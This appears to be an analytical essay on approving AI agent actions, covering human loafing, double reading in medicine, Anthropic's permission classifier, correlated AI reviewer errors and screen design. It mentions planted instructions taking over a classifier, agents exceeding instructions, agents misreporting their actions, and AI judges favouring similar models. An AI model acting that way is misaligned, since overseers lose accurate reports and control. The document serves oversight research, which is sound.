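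Real experts often agree closely. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite correlations between experts' judgements of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. When 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell, the average correlation was 0.60, which makes the 13 equivalent to about 1.6 people. These correlations are between the experts' estimates rather than their errors, so two perfect forecasters would have a correlation of 1. For correlations of this kind, *n* measures how much averaging raises the squared correlation between the forecast and the truth, compared with one typical forecaster.

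Broomell and Budescu also modelled why experts agree. In their model, each expert weighs several pieces of evidence and adds some random error. How closely the experts agree depends strongly on how correlated the pieces of evidence are. If two experts give every piece equal weight, they differ only because of their random errors. Low agreement between two approvers is therefore not always desirable, since it may only mean that one is careless.

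In their model, an extra expert typically improves the combined judgement more than an extra piece of evidence does, which favours adding people. But the model treats the pieces of evidence as interchangeable, each about equally correlated with the others. A configuration file that shows which database a command will reach isn't interchangeable with other evidence, because it can settle the question. If the first approver hasn't seen that file, adding a second who hasn't seen it either doesn't make up for the missing information.

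### When people know that someone else is checking

The calculations so far assume that reviewers work as hard in a team as they do alone. But people tend to make less effort in a group, which psychologists call social loafing. It is more common when nobody can identify each person's contribution and when a colleague already does the job well.

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether two people catch more of an automated system's mistakes than one. Skitka's NASA report *Automation*, which appears to describe the same experiment, gives the details. Students flew a simple flight simulator, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs. An automated aid announced most of the events that needed a response, but it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction six other times. The students knew that the gauges and the map were always right.

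On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either. If two students each missed 31% of the events independently, a pair would miss about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. With 48 one-person crews and 48 two-person crews, the experiment should have detected an improvement that large, though it could have missed a small one. The co-pilots could not press the buttons themselves and also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so distraction may explain some of the result. A display prompt to verify each instruction did not help. Teaching students about these errors reduced the wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but did not help them notice unannounced events.

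An agent's user often approves actions that an automatic filter has already passed. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, studied a similar arrangement with 42 students who searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half received boards on which a robot had supposedly marked the defects. The robot marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the session, then missed five. Students working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, while students working after the robot found 3.3 and so missed about twice as many.

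The two groups spent about the same time on each board, uncovered about the same area with the mouse and reported the same effort. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working after the robot kept up the routine of searching but thought less about what they saw. If so, a company that monitors how long its approvers spend on each request would not notice the problem. The evidence is modest, since the difference would narrowly fail a two-sided significance test and the students did not encounter the robot's errors until late in the session.

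Two people who inspect images without seeing each other's answers find more targets than one person working alone. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had students search 320 simulated X-rays, 10% of which contained a target letter. People working alone found 40% of the targets, and pairs found 71%. Two independent people who each found 40% would together find 64%. The pairs exceeded this because their members happened to find somewhat more individually, and independence predicts a combined result close to 71% from those higher rates. Pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 per session compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

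In a follow-up experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. These marks were accurate until the last quarter of the session, when they disappeared. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, and made far fewer false alarms. Even so, pairs found 67% of the targets in the last quarter, compared with 36% for people working alone. First inspectors knew that someone would see their marks and searched slightly longer than people working alone, which may have made up for the second inspectors' shorter searches.

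Cymek also reviews earlier experiments in which loafing did more harm. In a simulated chemical plant where people had other tasks to do, second inspectors cut their checking substantially, but only if they could see a reliable colleague's results. In another experiment with the same simulated plant, two people monitoring the automation together did about as much checking in total as one person. People proofreading a document after a very reliable colleague spent less time and missed more errors, but those who followed a less reliable colleague did not. Most of the conditions that encourage loafing apply to a developer who approves commands while writing code, after a filter that is nearly always right has checked them.

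### Double checks in hospitals

Some studies have linked double-checking by nurses to fewer medication errors. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one checker and 2.12 with two, a fall of 29%, although the study's authors doubted that so small a difference mattered to patients. In *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, double-checking was associated with a 30% lower risk of omitted doses. If a second nurse independently caught 60% of the errors that the first one missed, errors would fall by 60%.

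Other evidence is less clear. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital that moved from two checkers to one for certain medicines. Staff reported five errors in the seven months studied before the change and four in the same calendar months after it, far too few to show that the second check was useless. A systematic review found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates, partly because most studies did not establish whether the checks were independent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* reports that nurses often depart from the rules when they are busy or interrupted, or when no colleague is available. In some checks, the second nurse also hears the answer before checking it, so two signatures may represent little more than one judgement.

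Breast screening provides much larger numbers. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 Dutch screening X-rays. Two radiologists read each one without knowing the other's opinion, and either could recall the woman for further tests, so this was an any-can-block rule. The first reader found 616 cancers and the second found another 82. The second reader also raised the number of healthy women recalled from 2,312 to 2,842, or about six and a half more for each extra cancer found.

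The women had 866 cancers in all, including those that appeared before the next screening. The first reader caught 71% of them, and the two readers together caught 81%. A second reader of equal skill whose errors were independent of the first's would have found about 178 of the 250 cancers that the first one missed, more than twice the 82 found in practice. Some of the 250 were probably invisible on the X-ray or had not yet developed, much as a bad command can look harmless on the screen. Both catch rates would result if no reader could detect 18% of the cancers and equally skilled readers made independent errors on the rest. In that case, a third reader would find only about 11 more cancers among the 99,013 women.

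The extra cancers may also matter less than the average one. Of the invasive ones, 59% were low-grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader found, and Coolen and colleagues note that some such cancers might never have caused harm. They still favour two readers because radiologists account for less than a tenth of screening costs. In other fields, the errors a second approver catches could likewise have a smaller *L* than those the first catches, if the worst errors are also the most obvious.

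*Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* reports a smaller gain. Among 28,636 women, double reading found 148 cancers and single reading found 137, an 8% increase that is not far from the Dutch 13%. The difference in detection rates was not statistically significant, but a study with this many women could easily fail to confirm a real gain of this size.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a protocol in the Australian state of Victoria that calls in a third reader only if the first two disagree. This gives the same decisions as majority rule at lower cost. The invoice reviewers would disagree on about 10% of payments, so the company would pay for about 2.1 reviews per payment instead of three. The protocol still misses any cancer that both of the first two readers miss. Chen and Howe cite Wolfe's finding that when one searcher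 misses a rare target, the other tends to miss it too.

Two laboratory experiments also tested whether one reader could replace the first two if the time saved was used to read extra images containing known targets. People working this way became more willing to report a target, but their sensitivity showed no convincing improvement over double reading.

### A person and a classifier

Anthropic's test of permission prompts shows how two very different approvers overlap, because its testers and its auto mode classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. Anthropic gives enough figures to fill in every combination:

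| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person rejected** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a person or the classifier could block a command, they would stop 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. People rejected 13.6% of all the commands, but only 5% of those the classifier allowed. Because the classifier allowed so few, the true rate for that group could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

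If the errors had been independent, people would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of six. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, so the person and the classifier probably shared some errors. Perhaps certain commands looked less dangerous to both. The correlation is weak, though (about 0.09), and explains only a small part of the disappointing total. Even with independent errors, adding the person would have raised the total only to 90.5%. The main problem is that people rejected few commands of any kind. Someone who caught 60% of the classifier's misses would have raised the total to 95.6%.

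In the database example, if 1% of reset requests are bad and this classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of sound ones, only about 0.11% of the requests it allows are bad. A perfect reviewer of the allowed requests would save the company 58 cents per request after the $5 cost of review. A person who caught 5% of the bad ones and wrongly rejected 3% of the sound ones would lose the company about $6 per request. If a bad reset cost $500,000 instead of $5,000, the same person would save the company a net $22 or so per request, which is consistent with Anthropic's advice to keep personal review for high-stakes production changes.

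The rule for combining the two approvers' decisions matters far more than the overlap between them. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue, but it may also ask the user for permission. If the user's "Yes" then lets the action run, approval from either one is enough. If the testers had given the same answers about blocked commands under that rule, the pair would have stopped only the 137 commands that both rejected, or 13%. But users would probably look harder at a command that a classifier had just blocked. Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks for them.

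Better information seems to have helped the classifier more than a second opinion from the testers would have. After outside researchers at Apollo Research attacked it with synthetic dangerous actions, Anthropic improved it, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The comparison is rough because these attacks differ from the testers' commands.

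### AI reviewers that fail together

Since people add so little in this test, a company might prefer a second AI reviewer. It would be cheap and would not tire, but it might make the same mistakes as the first. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much language models' errors overlap.

Goel and colleagues' measure builds on an earlier one called error consistency. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, halfway between 82% and 100%, their error consistency is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for which wrong answer each model favors and how strongly.

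Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10% of bad actions. If their errors are independent, 1% of bad actions get past both. If their error consistency is 0.5, that rises to 5.5%, so the second reviewer catches 45% of the first one's misses instead of 90%.

Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. If that trend continues, each AI reviewer will miss less, but a second one will catch a smaller share of what the first one misses. The study does not show that any particular pair of today's reviewers makes the same mistakes. The models it tested are now old, and many of the tests used multiple-choice questions, which differ a good deal from deciding whether a user has authorised a command.

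They also found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges graded other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher marks even after adjusting for accuracy. A reviewer built on a model similar to the agent's may therefore be more likely to approve the agent's errors, and two such reviewers may approve the same errors.

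Using a different developer's model as the second reviewer may help, but the bias also appeared across model families. To test a candidate, a company can give both reviewers the same known bad actions, preferably ones its own agent has proposed, and count how many of the first reviewer's misses the second one catches.

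## Changing what reviewers see and decide on

A second approver who sees the same screen as the first tends to miss the same bad actions. A company can instead change the screen, when it asks for a decision, the evidence behind the request, or how often reviewers see a known error. Better information should raise *d′*. If it comes from outside the agent, it should also reduce the overlap between the agent's errors and the reviewer's misses. Some changes mostly move the cut-off *k*, so they raise *h* and *f* together.

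### What the screen shows

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three studies of people checking a web-browsing agent. In the first, 12 people used the agent's existing log, which lists every step. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent had guessed a child's ticket price it could not find, and only three people noticed.

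The second study compared shorter summaries of finished tasks. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design was tested on different tasks, and the agent got only two of them wrong per design, so the difference may reflect the tasks. Several people who accepted a wrong answer said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

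For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full log and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four finished tasks with the old display and four with the new one. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. Judging from the published figures, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, while wrong rejections fell from two to none. People who caught an error took 230 seconds with the new display, down from 271 with the old one. Those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

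The checklist may have failed to raise *h* because the researchers built it from the agent's reasoning. If that reasoning wrongly counted a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick, repeating the error the reviewer needed to find. The study was also small, so it could have missed a real change of 20 points in the catch rate.

Displays that add facts seem to work better. Hossain and colleagues tested four prompts, each used by 20 people. The first was the conventional prompt. The second added the exact details of the action, and the third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. The fourth reorganised the same facts around the action's combined effect, for example that a file about to go to an auditor contains raw invoice data.

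| Display | *h* | *f* | *d′* | *k* | Median time | Value, large invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 1.3 | 1.38 | 16 s | $42 |
| Exact details | 57% | 10% | 1.4 | 1.28 | 23 s | $53 |
| Instructions and log | 68% | 13% | 1.6 | 1.15 | 39 s | $63 |
| Combined effect | 76% | 14% | 1.8 | 1.07 | 33 s | $71 |

The last column applies these rates to the invoice example, where a review costs $1 with the short description and more with displays that take longer to review. Sensitivity rose and the cut-off fell. The lower cut-off alone would have raised *h* only to 57%, so most of the improvement came from reviewers getting better at telling the two kinds of request apart. On small invoices, all three richer displays lose more money than the short description because they take longer and lead to more wrong rejections.

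Reorganising the facts has a less certain benefit than providing them. After adjustment, people approved unsafe requests at a rate 7.9 percentage points lower with the combined-effect display than with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display.

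A longer account of the agent's work can also move the cut-off without adding any facts. In *Beyond Accuracy*, five AI models reviewed restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. Customer reviews exposing the problem were always on the screen. The researchers varied the assistant's account of how it had chosen, from no account to a detailed walk-through in which it claimed to have verified every requirement. They also varied whether each customer review had a label naming the restaurant.

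The AI reviewers caught nearly every error regardless of the account. But when the customer reviews had no such labels, wrong rejections rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one. *d′* hardly changed, while *k* fell from about 0.28 to −0.25. On large invoices, the few extra catches would be worth $1.40 a payment, while the extra wrong rejections would cost about $4.20. Naming the restaurants reduced the odds of a wrong rejection by about two-thirds. Three of the models still rejected more sound work as the accounts grew longer, while two Anthropic models barely changed.

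This result may not apply to people, who could well react in the opposite way. Explanations made Benk and Miller's participants more willing to accept a theme, and the new display in the browsing study made people more confident in wrong answers. The AI reviewers were also given the decisive evidence every time, so the experiment does not show whether a polished account can hide an error that reviewers would have to search for.

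### Hiding the agent's own account

Anthropic's auto mode classifier does not read the agent's explanations. This should reduce the covariance between the agent's errors and the classifier's misses, because the classifier does not read arguments based on the agent's mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that a file is the agent's own.

The classifier doesn't receive the results of the agent's earlier actions either. Those results can include files and web pages with planted instructions, which could otherwise take over the classifier as well as the agent. But without the results, the classifier can't check where the details of a requested action came from. If the agent asks to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

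When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the classifier did worse on a test of agents exceeding their instructions. Given only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest cases but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Including the user's messages avoided many of those wrong rejections. The test contained only 52 real cases, so it is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

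Hiding explanations might protect people in the same way, but people could also lose more than models do. A model can work out what a long command does, while many users need the explanation to understand it at all. Participants in the browsing study felt lost when a display cut them off from the agent's process. An explanation can also reveal that the agent has misunderstood the task. A user who has been talking with the agent for an hour has already absorbed its view, so hiding its last explanation may change little.

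A company could use separate software to describe the command's effects, and could show the agent's reasons only after the reviewer has formed a first opinion. To test whether this helps, it would have to randomly assign reviewers to judge the same actions with or without the agent's explanation, and measure both *h* and *f*.

### Plans, standing rules and checkpoints

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. If 1% of steps are bad and a plan has 20 steps, about 18% of plans contain a bad step. The reviewer makes one-twentieth as many decisions, and a much larger share of them involve an error. Both changes should improve *h*. Users do reject plans far more often than single commands.

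However, reviewers cannot catch an agent's later mistakes by checking its plan. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people use existing agents and found that the most common error was a mismatch between what the agent said it was doing and what it did. In one case, the agent's list of actions gave July 4 as the start of a hotel stay, while the screenshot showed July 9. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* cites research in which taking part in planning did not give users an appropriate level of trust.

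Reviewers can decide even earlier by setting standing rules. In Yan's experiment, one group decided on each action separately. A second group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and then supervised the same simulated day. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the second group blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the user's request, compared with 60% for the first group.

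The main reason was that people chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, people had approved 133. The two designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't establish why this group approved more, but fewer prompts did not by themselves make people stricter.

An agent can also learn when to ask. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts its questions to the user's past decisions and asks less often if the user has approved at least 90% of requests. Someone who approves every request without reading it would also reach 90%, so the agent could drop its checks because its reviewer was careless. The test of Hedwig used simulated developers and only 11 file operations, too few to show how often this would happen.

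Zhou and colleagues instead calculate when a user should look. The people they watched usually followed the same sequence. They confirmed whether the result was right, went back through the steps to find the first error, corrected it and waited while the agent redid the work. Let *T*(*i*, *j*) be the expected time still to come if the user has confirmed everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*:

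*T*(*i*, *j*) = *t* + *P*₀*T*\*(*j*) + Σ *P*ₘ[*D*ₘ + *C*ₘ + *R*ₘ + *T*\*(*m* − 1)]

Here *t* is the time to confirm the result at step *j*, and *P*₀ is the chance that the steps since *i* contain no error. *P*ₘ is the chance that the first error occurs at step *m*, and the sum runs over every *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. An error at *m* adds the time to search the steps up to *m* (*D*ₘ), correct the agent (*C*ₘ) and redo the work from *m* to *j* (*R*ₘ). *T*\* is the expected time remaining from a given step if the user makes all later checks at the best points. The model finds those points by working backwards from the last step.

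Each check adds *t*, but checking less often leaves more work to search and redo when there is an error. In a simulated task of 16 steps, it is best to check after nearly every step if each step is at most 70% likely to be right, and only at the end if each is 99% likely.

Zhou and colleagues compared this schedule with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each confirmation took 38% less time because people had to consider only the latest steps.

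The experiment measured time, so it does not show whether people caught more errors. Smaller checks might well raise *d′*, but the model assumes a perfect reviewer. Once the user has confirmed a step, the model treats everything before it as correct, so if the user misses an error at one checkpoint, they do not search that part of the work at the next. In 5 of the 40 trials with the first eight users, people failed to identify the error. The model also assumes that the agent can redo bad work, but redoing work does not help after the agent has deleted a database. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require a check before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

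### Evidence the agent did not choose

Reviewers can catch some errors by checking information that doesn't come through the agent. In the browsing study, a participant ordering food read in the log that the agent had added three items to the basket. The participant believed this, although the basket in the browser held only two. In Alexey Grigorev's case, the agent's explanation left out that the production database would be deleted. A preview that listed the database among the things to be deleted would have shown this.

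Evidence of this kind should raise *d′* on exactly the cases where the agent is wrong, and so lower the covariance. It loses that advantage if the agent writes the test or picks the screenshot, because the same misunderstanding can then shape both the action and the evidence for it.

The combined-effect display that Hossain and colleagues tested is meant to draw on an independent monitor, which records what the agent does and which files it used to make others, without reading the agent's description of its work. If part of the history is missing, the monitor reports a gap instead of treating the action as safe. In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor detected 89% of 120 violations. When it also blocked the actions it flagged, unsafe effects fell from 43% to 5% for one agent.

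The reviewers in the experiment saw correct statements of each action's effect. In practice, the monitor would miss some violations, and the screen would then look reassuring. If reviewers still caught 76% of the violations that the monitor detected and between 0% and 45% of the rest, they would catch between 68% and 73% of all violations.

Reviewers also have to understand what the evidence means. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people usually recognised a defect once they had produced output that revealed it, so an automatic test for the particular risk could help many of those who never produced such output. But the people who found the evidence themselves may have been better at interpreting it, so others might be less likely to recognise the defect.

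### Known errors in the stream

People miss more errors when errors are rare, so a company could deliberately add some to the actions its reviewers check. Many countries require airports to do something similar with baggage screeners. Software inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags, then displays a message that the threat was fake.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea with students searching for letters. In their first experiment, 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a target. Students found more of these targets when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained one and showed them where it was after they answered. Three further experiments also found a benefit. In the last, the detection rate rose from 68.7% to 74.4%.

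The benefit depended on what the added displays contained. In the second experiment, people searched for a T or an O. When all the added targets were Ts, people found more of the ordinary Ts but no more of the Os. Eye-tracking in the third experiment showed that this was because people looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often, not because they searched more of the display. The benefit did not require feedback, although people who received it did better overall. Given the result for Ts and Os, adding known errors of only one obvious kind, such as commands that wipe a disk, may not help a reviewer notice an email to the wrong customer.

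False alarms did not measurably increase, and Becker and colleagues suggest that the method improved sensitivity. But false alarms were too rare for them to calculate *d′*. If the cut-off alone had moved, the rise from 68.7% to 74.4% would have come with an increase in false alarms from, say, 1% to about 1.5%, which would have been easy to miss.

Chen and Howe's 2016 experiments used targets that were harder to recognise. At the same workload, they compared double reading with a single reader who spent the time saved on extra images that always contained a target. The extra images raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. Participants were told about them, since a clinic could not hide them from its radiologists.

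With letters as targets, the results were unclear. With blurred discs that resembled tumours, people found more targets, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and *d′* was no better than with double reading. Chen and Howe concluded that the method was not worth a clinical trial. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Becker and colleagues compared added targets with ordinary searching and let the added targets increase the workload, by a fifth in the first experiment and by a third in later ones. Added targets may therefore improve on ordinary searching without improving on double reading.

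In the invoice example, a rise in *f* from 7% to 20% would cost about $2.60 a payment. A gain of three percentage points in *h* would more than cover that on large invoices. No gain in *h* could cover it on small ones, because the average loss from bad payments is only $2. If a company instead got the gain that Becker and colleagues found, with no extra wrong rejections, that gain would be worth $5.70 on a large invoice and 11 cents on a small one. The experiment that produced that gain added one display for every three ordinary ones. Adding fake payments at the same ratio would cost about 33 cents per real payment, so the method would still lose money on small invoices.

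For agents, the fakes should resemble the errors the agent makes, and approving one must do no harm. The fakes should also be spread through the day, because Chen and Howe report that the effect of a burst of targets fades within a few dozen trials. Fakes can both raise and measure *h*, so a company that stops using them should expect *h* to fall below the rate it measured.

### Time per decision

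Most of these changes take up the same reviewer's time. A reviewer who spends 16 seconds on each short description can answer about 220 requests an hour, while one who spends 33 seconds on each combined-effect display can answer about 108. If 1% of requests are bad in both cases, the faster reviewer sees 2.2 bad requests an hour and catches 1.0, and the slower one sees 1.1 and catches 0.8. The reviewer using short descriptions therefore stops more bad actions per hour, as long as another equally risky request is always waiting and would otherwise run unchecked.

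Ranking the actions by risk reverses this result. The agent in the earlier example takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them bad. In 55 minutes, a reviewer can check the riskiest 204 actions with the short description or the riskiest 100 with the combined-effect display. The first group contains about 9 bad actions and the second about 8.2. At the catch rates in the experiment, the reviewer would stop about 4 bad actions with the short description and about 6 with the combined-effect display.

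Reviewing fake requests with known errors takes up part of the same 55 minutes. If one request in six were fake, the reviewer would have time for only 83 real ones instead of 100. The 17 dropped would be the least risky, so raising the catch rate from 76% to about 78% would be enough to stop as many bad actions as before.
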